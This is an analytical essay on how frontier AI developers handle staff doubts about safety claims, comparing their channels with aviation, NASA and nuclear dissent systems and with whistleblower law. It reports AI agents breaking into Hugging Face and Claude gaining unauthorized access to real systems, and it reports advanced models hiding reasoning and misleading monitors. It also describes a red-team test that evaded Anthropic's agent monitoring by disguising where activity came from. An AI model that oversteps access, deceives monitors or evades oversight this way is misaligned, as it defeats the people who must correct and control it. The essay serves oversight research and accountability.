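Benton writes that many safety researchers feel trapped, because less conscientious people will take their companies' place if they stop, and they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. Suppose Anthropic's leaders put the chance of disaster at 10 percent if the company stays in the race and 12 percent if it drops out. On those invented figures, they should continue. Then an employee persuades them that AI is twice as dangerous as they thought, which makes the figures 20 and 24 percent. They should still continue, and their reason is now stronger, because dropping out would add four points of risk instead of two.

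On this reasoning, everyone at a company can agree that the danger is terrible and still have no reason to stop. An employee who wanted to change the decision would have to challenge the comparison between the two figures. They could argue that rivals might be less reckless than the leaders think, might be hurrying only because Anthropic is ahead, or might slow down if Anthropic did. An exaggerated fear of rivals inflates the 12 percent figure. Coxon made a challenge of this kind when he told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead.

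The reasoning could also be correct, and basing a decision on an argument one is willing to defend is not a defensive routine. The reasoning would become one if employees could discuss the danger but not question the comparison in front of the people who rely on it.

Amodei changed his position that month. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) covered his new essay on September 12, four days after Coxon resigned. In the essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His two reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer. He did not give Coxon's resignation as a reason. He thought even an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

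Amodei's plan has three steps. Frontier companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's; companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress; and governments would seek a global agreement. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step on its own, but the limits depend on other companies and on governments. Amodei added that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

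This is a coherent answer to the trap, because if every company slows down together, none of them hands the lead to a less careful rival. It also leaves Anthropic free to continue at full speed until the others agree. In a second essay in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected the comparison of AI development to a dice roll with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers can lower the chance by building carefully. That is a fair objection to any single figure, including the ones above, but it also makes the quality of a company's evidence of careful building more important.

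### The claim that misalignment risk was low

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic published a long assessment of the catastrophic risks from the models it had as of July 15. Part of it covered misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

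Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument on eight claims that work roughly like layers of protection. It argues that the models probably lack strong abilities to do harm unnoticed, and that a model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects its behavior everywhere without Anthropic knowing. It also argues that harm from misalignment that appears only in certain situations is probably small, and that if a model did try to cause harm, monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage. The report lists ways it might be wrong, such as models having stronger hidden abilities than Anthropic believes, or recognizing tests more often.

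METR, which had also examined the Hugging Face break-in, reviewed this argument in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) judged that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. The reviewers called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

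A simplified calculation shows why it matters which layer the conclusion depends on. Suppose a model has a 2 percent chance of being capable of a catastrophe, a 20 percent chance of being misaligned in a way that would lead it to attempt one, and a 50 percent chance of getting past the safeguards. If these chances are independent, the risk is

0.02 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.002,

or one in 500. If a later model is certainly capable, and nothing else has changed, the risk is 0.20 × 0.50, or one in ten. The figures are invented, and in reality a more capable model would probably also be better at evading the safeguards. But a company that is safe mainly because its models are weak becomes less safe each time it improves them, and a good record until then says little about the safeguards. NASA misread the shuttle's safe landings in a similar way.

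### What the public version left out

METR's reviewers read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. Those examples led them to conclude that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much, even if every sentence in that version was true.

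According to the blog ai.rud.is (2026), the public version did disclose that Anthropic's monitoring did not cover all work by AI agents and that there were simple ways to disable it. Anthropic withheld the details to keep them out of search engines and training data. This is a good reason, because a future model could learn from published weaknesses how to avoid being caught. But readers learned from METR that the missing examples made Anthropic's monitoring look worse, which Anthropic could have told them without describing any of the examples.

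*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a second claim, which also differed, about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

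The published wording was defensible, but it left out the doubt, much as Marshall's summary of the O-ring problem had left out temperature. The doubt mattered because Anthropic had set a threshold meant to give early warning of AI that automates research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

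METR (2026) had made a similar criticism in May, when it found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic thus keeps letting outsiders publish the opinion that its arguments are too weak. It had the right to veto the October review or remove parts of it, and did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic's feedback led only to minor changes and did not alter their conclusions. Neither Thiokol nor Boeing invited comparable criticism from outsiders before its product failed.

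This evidence has limits. The October review was "relatively lightweight" and relied entirely on a document Anthropic had written. METR saw much more for its November work, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence it found most informative. Anthropic removed that evidence, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. Readers therefore have to take METR's word that it interpreted the evidence correctly, and Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic socially to count as independent. Benton, for example, was leaving Anthropic to join METR.

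Preparing records for an outsider can still expose mistakes that a company has missed. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and reported three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the search had overlooked a set of transcripts containing a fourth case. Staff noticed the missing transcripts in August while assembling files for METR. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious.

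### Staff doubts about unreleased models

*Scoop: Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release* (Mills, 2026), published in Axios on November 24, reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Mills's sources said these models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that the most advanced had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written misleading explanations for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

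An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. As an example, the spokesperson said the company had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security. Neither spokesperson, as quoted, disputed that employees had these doubts.

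Mills had more than two dozen sources, which is a lot for a story of this kind, but readers cannot tell how many worked at each company or at neither, or how they knew what "many" of their colleagues believed. Worried people are also more likely than others to talk to a reporter. Some sources said that executives had lost touch with the severity of the risks, whereas Marks had written that concern generally rises with seniority. Both could be right if senior people worry about superintelligence in general but underestimate the problems with the model they are about to ship, though readers cannot tell from anonymous quotations whether this is the case.

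Hubinger could write under his own name that AI might kill everyone, but people who doubted that particular models were safe to release spoke only anonymously. They may have feared their employers. They may also have been bound by confidentiality, which would have kept even an employee who trusted every manager from speaking openly.

The report also suggests that employees discuss stopping, but it is unknown whether they discuss it with anyone who could make it happen. Anthropic also brings up the idea with job applicants. In Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic candidates face blunt money question*, one applicant recalled an interviewer asking how they would feel if the company gave up on AI for safety reasons and its stock went to zero. The question may help Anthropic hire people who would accept such a decision. But applicants have good reason to give the answer they think the interviewer wants, and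 a hypothetical shutdown is much easier to discuss than canceling a model that colleagues have spent months building.

### Openness, substitution or self-interest

The simplest explanation of Anthropic's behavior is that the company is open. It raised its own risk rating, let METR criticize the reasoning, and published facts that could only embarrass it. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several from the August document, including a case of unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources. According to The Next Web, the most serious disclosure was that contractors had held 133 million chats over eleven months with the filters against biological and chemical weapons misuse turned off. Most coverage led with the misalignment rating instead, as The Next Web noted, perhaps because journalists, like companies, find it easier to discuss a general danger than a specific failure.

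Critics suspect that Anthropic talks about danger instead of acting on it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list by Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, of company actions that seemed at odds with its warnings. Anthropic had signed deals for $500 billion in computing power and was spending heavily on speeding up its own AI research. It had also dropped its commitment to slow or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control. Of the three, the last bears directly on stopping. A written commitment would have given an employee with doubts something to cite. Without one, the employee has to persuade executives who are free to continue.

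Amodei answered Calvin publicly and at length. He said the investments were ordinary business that predated his call for pacing, defended the new policy as necessary flexibility, and conceded that the company had handled some other matters badly. He then listed choices that had cost Anthropic money, including strict safeguards against biological misuse and a delay to its model Mythos. These choices show that the company has done more than talk, but most of them restrict how people can use a model or when they get it, rather than whether Anthropic builds it.

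Others think the alarm serves the company's interests. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed slowing down. A limit that holds every company to the same pace would tend to keep the leader in front. Frightening claims may also make a product sound powerful, though they can backfire. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the writer Cal Newport found the replies to Coxon more shocking than Coxon's resignation.

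Self-interest does not explain Coxon's and Benton's actions well, since both left and one gave up his stock. It could better explain which remedies Anthropic prefers, even if no one is lying. Executives can sincerely fear AI and still find it easiest to believe in solutions that suit their company. Karpf himself granted that Amodei's concern might be genuine.

These explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different expectations. If Anthropic is open in the sense that matters for safety, doubts about a particular model should sometimes delay or cancel it. If talk is replacing action, the warnings should get stronger while the schedule stays the same. A company acting mainly from self-interest should accept limits that bind its rivals and resist those that bind it alone. The delayed pretraining run is the most useful evidence here because the schedule did change. But Anthropic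 has not said who asked for the delay, how long it lasted, or whether anyone wanted to cancel the run and was overruled.

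## Reporting channels, dissent procedures and outside reviewers

Most of the people in these cases had somewhere to take a concern. Nearly all the Boeing employees who did delegated work for the FAA knew how to report undue pressure, and OpenAI opened an anonymous hotline more than two years before it dismissed three safety researchers. How much such a channel helps depends on who receives a doubt, who has to answer it, and who controls the career of the person who raised it. Organizations have settled these matters in very different ways:

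| Arrangement | Who receives the doubt | Who must answer it | Who controls the doubter's career |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | NASA, for the whole US aviation industry | Nobody | An employer who does not learn who reported |
| Formal dissent at NASA | The next manager up | That manager, then each level above on appeal | NASA, partly through a separate chain of command |
| Differing professional opinions at the US nuclear regulator | A panel of colleagues | A senior manager, in writing | The same agency |
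| Company hotline | Usually compliance, legal or personnel staff | Whoever the company's policy names | The company |
| Embedded outside reviewers | Evaluators working inside the company | The company, if it has agreed to | The company |

### Reports to an agency that cannot punish

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and barely missed the ground. They told United, which warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA pilots. The FAA started a national reporting program in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. NASA still runs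 the program, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of what went wrong. Analysts read it and may call the sender. They then remove names and other identifying details, date-stamp the sender's identification slip and mail it back, and put the account in a public database. If the hazard looks urgent, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it.

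A sender who keeps the returned slip can avoid a penalty if the FAA later finds that they broke a rule. The FAA waives the penalty as long as the sender mailed the report within ten days, broke the rule inadvertently and had no other violation in the previous five years. The waiver does not cover accidents, crimes or incompetence, and the FAA can still put the violation on record. This limited immunity gives pilots a reason to report even if they think nobody will act on what they write. Most hotlines offer no such benefit, so an employee who believes speaking up is futile has no reason to use them.

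NASA has received more than two million aviation safety reports and says it has never revealed who sent one. The reports can't show how common a hazard is, because people choose what to report and the immunity offered to reporters attracts those who have broken a rule. NASA also can't make anyone act on the reports. After the Lion Air crash in 2018, several American pilots complained to NASA about the 737 MAX, and one captain called its flight manual "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient". Journalists found the complaints in the database in March 2019, after the second crash. Some described trouble with the autopilot on, when MCAS does not operate, so those were probably about something else. The captain was right about the manual, but NASA had no authority over it.

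A similar system for AI developers would have trouble keeping people anonymous. Perhaps six people ran the test that exposed a weak safeguard, and their managers know all six, whereas thousands of pilots might have flown a given route at the wrong altitude. Immunity would also work differently, because the FAA can promise not to use its own powers against a pilot, while an AI researcher mainly fears being fired by a private company. The neutral recipient is easier to copy. Its staff could notice that employees of three competing developers had reported the same flaw, which United and TWA had no way of doing.

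### Formal dissent at NASA

After the Columbia accident, NASA gave certain engineers, safety officials and doctors "technical authority". They report to headquarters through their own chains of command, and a program manager who wants to depart from a technical requirement needs their approval. The program manager, who still runs the budget and schedule and would suffer from a delay, therefore can't decide alone that the hardware is good enough.

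At NASA, anyone who disagrees with a decision can accept it, disagree but support it, or dissent formally. In a formal dissent, the two sides jointly write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations. They take this document to the next manager up, who has to decide, and the dissenter can appeal as far as the agency's head. Before Challenger, Marshall's managers told their director that Thiokol's objection had been resolved. It would be much harder to make that claim in a document that the objectors had helped to write.

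Dissenters can still be overruled, as happened at NASA in 2006. The agency's chief engineer and its head of safety both voted against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam could still break off from parts of the fuel tank. Michael Griffin, who ran the agency, overruled them. They recorded their objections but did not appeal, since the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery returned safely, the two officials kept their jobs, and it was clear who had accepted the risk and why.

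The system faced a harder test in June 2024, when Boeing's Starliner capsule leaked helium and lost five thrusters while carrying two astronauts to the space station. Boeing argued that the capsule could bring them home safely. NASA's engineers disagreed for weeks about whether it could, partly because ground tests suggested that heat was deforming a seal inside the thrusters. Managers described the disagreement at press conferences. On August 24, NASA decided to bring the capsule back empty, and its technical authorities took part in the decision. The astronauts came home on a SpaceX capsule the following March.

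NASA applied the rule that Thiokol's engineers had lost in 1986, and kept the astronauts where they were because nobody could show that the thrusters would work, even though nobody could prove that they would fail. Starliner landed without trouble, and Boeing could say that it had been right, but one good landing does not settle that. In February 2026, NASA classified the flight as a mishap of the most serious type, and its new head, Jared Isaacman, criticized leadership and decision-making more harshly than the hardware. Some staff told investigators about shouting in meetings and said that managers had dismissed views they did not want to hear. NASA still made a cautious decision, which suggests that a formal procedure can make up for some bad behavior, though perhaps only under close public attention.

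AI developers' published policies describe little that resembles technical authority. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 developers against practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was zero, and only Anthropic, which scored 75 percent, described such a post in detail. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. An engineer who wants to contest a release has to know who decides, but the policies often left unclear who had the final say, or a veto, over decisions such as pausing development. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company might do more than it writes down.

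### Differing professional opinions at the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lets any employee challenge an agency position by filing a "differing professional opinion". A small panel reviews it, and the employee can suggest candidates for one seat. The panel reports to a senior manager. Unlike a hotline report, which may go unanswered, a properly filed opinion must receive a written decision from that manager, and the employee can appeal.

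In 2013, Michael Peck, a former senior inspector for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, filed a differing professional opinion with the agency. He argued that the plant should shut down until its owner had shown that key equipment could survive an earthquake on nearby faults. A review panel disagreed, and Peck lost his appeal in 2014. The NRC released the file, so outsiders can compare his argument with the reply.

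The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) dissent procedures do less for the dissenter's career than for the technical argument. In the agency's own surveys, some employees who had used the procedures reported lower performance ratings, exclusion from work and lost promotions. These were the perceptions of a small number of people, and someone already on bad terms with a manager may be more likely to file. But they are what we would expect from Burris's research on employees who speak up to challenge existing practices. The panel disbands after judging the technical argument, and the dissenter goes back to a supervisor who may have written the disputed position. The NRC could learn more by comparing how dissenters' ratings changed after they filed with how ratings changed for colleagues in similar jobs over the same years.

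### What hotline records show

In 2020, accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch published the largest study of company hotlines. According to AIWI's *AI Companies*, part of a campaign for developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, the study analyzed nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded American companies. Companies whose employees made more internal reports later faced fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits.

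This is good evidence that executives are wrong to treat a lack of hotline reports as a healthy sign. It's weaker evidence that a hotline prevents lawsuits, because a well-run company may both encourage reports and give people fewer reasons to sue. The reports also cover everything people complain about at work, such as harassment, theft and bookkeeping. A compliance officer can usually investigate these familiar problems without special knowledge. But investigating a claim that a model's monitoring would miss sabotage requires someone who understands the monitoring, and that person may well have built it.

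### What AI developers promise their staff

OpenAI (2026) published a revised Raising Concerns Policy in January. Employees can go to a manager or to the personnel, compliance or legal departments, or report anonymously through a hotline called the Integrity Line. The policy forbids retaliation and recognizes employees' right to go to government agencies, but otherwise bars them from revealing trade secrets.

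AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive that any frontier developer has published. The policy grew from three pages to 13 and now treats AI safety as a separate category, with examples such as gaps in testing and violations of OpenAI's own safety framework. OpenAI promises to acknowledge a report within two business days and send an update within 30. In cases of retaliation, discrimination or harassment, it also promises to check on the person 30 to 45 days after closing the case. But the policy states no right to appeal an outcome and leaves unclear how independent the compliance team is of the lawyers and executives. AIWI had discussed the earlier version with OpenAI's leaders, who said they were already rewriting it.

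The other companies have published less. Anthropic has released a policy on reporting violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will manage catastrophic risks. Under the version of the scaling policy in force in 2025, staff could report violations anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive post then held by one of the company's founders. Complaints about the officer went to the board. AIWI said that, as of January 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their whistleblowing policies. All three have said something about them, mostly in codes of conduct or answers to a survey.

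That survey came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI. In November 2025, it scored developers' whistleblowing systems from 0 to 10 on about 30 criteria in five groups:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels, access and coverage | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
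| Investigation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Governance and quality checks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Provisions on AI safety | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

The three leaders scored well for receiving reports but poorly for what happens afterwards. No company got points for allowing appeals, for outside certification of its system, or for measuring whether the system worked. The scores also depend heavily on what outsiders could see. Google told the institute that it acknowledges reports within seven days and gives an outcome within 90, and that people can go to regulators if it misses a deadline. The institute still gave Google no points for prompt acknowledgment, probably because nobody outside the company could read the policy.

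The scores predate OpenAI's revision and Anthropic's new policy, but they are easy to update because each group score is the plain average of its criteria and the overall score is the average of the five groups. OpenAI had zeros for acknowledging reports within a week and for giving feedback within three months. If its two new deadlines earn full marks on these criteria, its investigation score would rise from 2.2 to 6.2 and its overall score from 4.8 to 5.6, moving it from second place to first. Full marks for making its policy accessible would raise Anthropic's overall score from 4.7 to 5.0, though it may deserve less, since the published policy covers only one kind of violation.

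The survey asked which concerns each policy explicitly covered. Anthropic and Google included misleading statements to regulators, evaluators or the public, and gaps between public claims and internal practice. OpenAI did not, and it scored zero on the matching criterion. That score matters more than OpenAI's rank because an employee who thinks a safety claim is false has exactly this kind of concern. The employee might be able to report it under another heading, such as pressure to suppress safety concerns, but would have to work out which one. xAI listed only violations of laws and regulations, which would exclude most doubts about whether a model is safe.

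### Who investigates, and what the board sees

At OpenAI, the compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations. Technical experts and senior leaders also take part in reviewing AI safety concerns. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out in late 2025 that lawyers who receive a complaint may later have to defend the company against the person who made it. Giving compliance staff the central role reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all said that the people who handle reports can investigate senior management and hire outside experts without asking permission. This was the most favorable answer available, and outsiders can't check whether it is true of any of the four companies.

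A report at OpenAI may not reach the board. OpenAI says "certain issues may also be shared" with the board's audit committee, and AIWI says a safety concern could also reach the board's Safety and Security Committee. This wording leaves the choice to the managers who handle the report. At NASA, by contrast, the dissenter decides whether to appeal. Anthropic's 2025 rules required the Responsible Scaling Officer to tell the board regularly about substantiated cases of serious noncompliance, so directors heard about a complaint only if the officer had found it justified. Google told the institute that its board or audit committee shares responsibility for the whistleblowing system, while xAI named only its compliance or legal department.

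None of these companies publishes outcomes. AIWI wants them to report how many concerns they received and resolved, how many people complained of retaliation, and what share of those who raised concerns have since left. AIWI cites a 2024 study of about 70 Dutch companies, 54 percent of which already published statistics on whistleblowing.

Employees seem to have noticed the gap. AIWI interviewed current and former staff of frontier developers and found that many did not know or understand their company's system. One respondent to its anonymous survey expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation", the slow damage that Milliken and colleagues described. AIWI has not said how many people it spoke to, and people who distrust their employer may be more eager to talk to a whistleblowing charity. AIWI also warns employees that internal whistleblowers account for over 90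 percent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. However, most people report internally first, so they would account for most retaliation cases even if internal reporting were no riskier than going outside.

Staff concerns can also reach the right people without changing anything. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* summarizes a *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Executives had asked for faster testing, according to company emails, and the testing went ahead without proper security checks. If that account is right, the staff needed someone with the power to delay the tests more than they needed another reporting channel.

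### Reviewers with a desk inside the company

Amodei and Altman both promised in the fall of 2026 to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access much like an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could work. Bank examiners, meat inspectors and nuclear inspectors already do something similar.

Outside reviewers can find more problems when they work inside the company. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Changing one software setting made the agents' activity appear to come from somewhere else, so the monitoring was likely to miss it. METR said this would have been very hard to notice without knowing how Anthropic's systems fit together. An evaluator who could only send prompts to a model from outside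 could not have found it.

The second trial was METR and Redwood's investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in. They planned two days on site but needed six. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries to review, so they left much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable and cost about $400,000. They could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. In September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it had restricted the information available to the investigators.

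Charnock and colleagues recommend a much more ambitious arrangement than either trial. Evaluators would stay at the company permanently and have the same access as its senior safety researchers. The company would have to explain any refusal to provide information. The evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The company could remove sensitive details but not unwelcome findings, and the evaluators would tell readers whether the missing material affected the conclusions. A named executive would have to respond, and serious disputes would go to the board and, as the practice matures, to a government body. In October, METR chose to tell readers that the examples Anthropic withheld mattered, and these terms would have required it to do so.

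Charnock and colleagues expect that employees may also talk more freely to such an evaluator down the hall than through a formal channel, and may mention concerns they have not raised with management. They list this among the risks to the company's intellectual property. To reduce those risks, they suggest that companies could supervise evaluators, log what they do and keep them away from unrelated work. Each measure is reasonable on its own, but an employee is unlikely to confide in a supervised evaluator. The October dismissals may have made OpenAI's staff even warier.

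A company could keep most of the protection by monitoring documents but not conversations. Evaluators might privately interview a random sample of staff each quarter. Because the employees would be chosen at random, they would not have to explain why they wanted to talk, and managers could not treat an interview as a sign of disloyalty. With enough interviews, evaluators could also report a widespread doubt without identifying anyone who held it.

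### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with President Trump. They agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, hire outside auditors and have an independent board committee review progress. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves". Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

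The companies, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, accepted deadlines in December. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each must form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31. By January 31, 2027, minimum standards for those controls are due and the companies will "aim to" hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for completing any of their work.

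A company can easily hire an auditor in under a month if nobody has specified what the auditor must be allowed to see. The five deadlines do not give employees the right to speak to the auditor or require anyone to publish the results. The internal safety teams will face the same conflict of duties as the Boeing engineers who acted for the FAA. A company could reduce this conflict by having the board committee hire each team's leader, set the leader's pay and approve any dismissal, much as NASA's technical authorities answer to someone other than the program manager.

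The accord is better than nothing. When a board committee has a scheduled meeting, the company has to tell it something, and directors who have seen a warning in writing will find it harder to claim later that they did not know. The accord also covers Meta and xAI, which scored far below the others in the institute's ratings.

### Consent, secrecy and complaints that go nowhere

All of these outside reviews depend on the developer's permission. Charnock and colleagues even suggest that a company might keep the right to withdraw from an assessment before the findings are published, which could persuade reluctant companies to take part but would also mislead readers. Suppose ten companies undergo an assessment, four do badly, and three of those four withdraw. Readers will see seven reports, six of them favorable, and conclude that the industry is in good shape. Withdrawals would be less misleading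 if the evaluator could announce them.

Companies answer that compulsory openness puts conscientious developers at a disadvantage, because a developer that invites evaluators in may face embarrassing findings and lawsuits that a more secretive competitor avoids. Charnock and colleagues concede that this risk might deter companies from voluntary assessments. The companies' objection is a good argument for requiring the same scrutiny of every frontier developer, but it doesn't justify letting each one choose which findings to release.

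Evaluators also depend on the company's permission to return. Few organizations can do this work, and one that a company refuses to invite back loses its access and perhaps its main reason for existing. This can affect how an evaluator words a report even if nobody threatens it. Longer contracts that a company cannot cancel over a bad finding would help, as would having someone other than the company choose the evaluator. Restrictions on later employment, like the one-year ban on some American bank examiners taking jobs at banks they have supervised, would reduce the temptation to go easy on a possible future employer.

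The most common failure is probably that a company thanks the employee, opens a case, sends an update within 30 days and closes the case without changing anything. The journalist who wrote Transformer's article has worked with many whistleblowers and says almost all of them had tried an official channel before going to the press. These are only the people for whom the channel failed, so their cases don't show how often channels succeed. But a channel can meet every deadline in OpenAI's policy and still change nothing, and employees who have used it once may be less likely to try again. Such a channel may be worse than none, because the company can point to it as proof that it listens.

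If a developer receives 40 doubts about its safety claims in a year and rejects them all, the doubts may have been mistaken, or the company may not have considered them properly. The count alone can't show which, so an independent reviewer would have to read some of the files. If half of the doubts were sound, five files picked at random would include at least one sound doubt about 98 percent of the time, so an afternoon's reading would very likely expose a company that rejects doubts regardless of merit. If only four were sound, a sample of five would miss them all 57 percent of the time. To be sure of finding a single important warning that the company overlooked, the reviewer would have to read every file.

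## Legal protection and the financial cost of speaking

OpenAI's published policy forbids retaliation, but AIWI warns that it may not be legally binding. An employee who loses their job after questioning a safety claim may therefore have to rely on the law. Most employees in the United States work at will, which means that an employer can dismiss them for any reason or none, unless a statute, a contract or a court-made exception forbids the reason.

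### Dangerous but not illegal

Most whistleblower protections cover reports of illegal conduct. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) counts 44 states that forbid dismissals contrary to public policy, but courts there have required whistleblowers to identify a specific statute that the employer violated. California's general whistleblower law also covers only illegal acts, while New York's extends to serious dangers to public health or safety. Federal law protects workers industry by industry, including those in aviation, mining and nuclear power, but has no such protection for AI workers.

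A company may break no law by making a weak safety claim. No statute forbade launching a shuttle at 31°F, so a law that protects only reports of illegal acts would probably not have covered Roger Boisjoly's objection. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes a similar hypothetical problem at an AI company. Routine tests show that users can trick the company's new model into carrying out cyberattacks that would do tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. To keep up with its rivals, the company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to get around, and it misrepresents the test results in public. An employee then tells a government agency in confidence. Bullock and Arnold think a prosecutor might find a crime in this after a disaster, but they doubt that the employee would have any legal recourse if fired.

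### What SB 53 protects

California has since passed a law that partly fills the gap. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies may not retaliate against a "covered employee" who has reasonable cause to believe, even mistakenly, that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53's safety rules.

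The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
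- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

An employee who doubts a safety claim may find the second ground more useful. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company makes them in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Large developers must also follow the safety framework they publish. An employee can therefore report a violation if they know that executives hid a failed test, but probably not if they think the evidence for a claim is thin and the executives sincerely and reasonably believe the claim.

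The employee in Bullock and Arnold's example would be better off under SB 53 but might still not be protected. Damage of tens of millions of dollars is far below the $1 billion threshold, so the danger would count as catastrophic only if the attacks could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. A court might also decide that a model following a hacker's instructions had human oversight. If the risk was not catastrophic, SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk would not apply either, though the company might have broken its own framework.

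SB 53's own whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, not contractors or outside evaluators. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility. Other employees can still report violations of SB 53 under California's general whistleblower law. But an engineer in pretraining, Jacob Coxon's field, would be left out if they had no formal responsibility for risk and saw a danger but could not point to a violation.

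SB 53 protects covered employees who take concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a covered colleague who can investigate. It does not protect them if they go to a journalist or an outside group such as METR.

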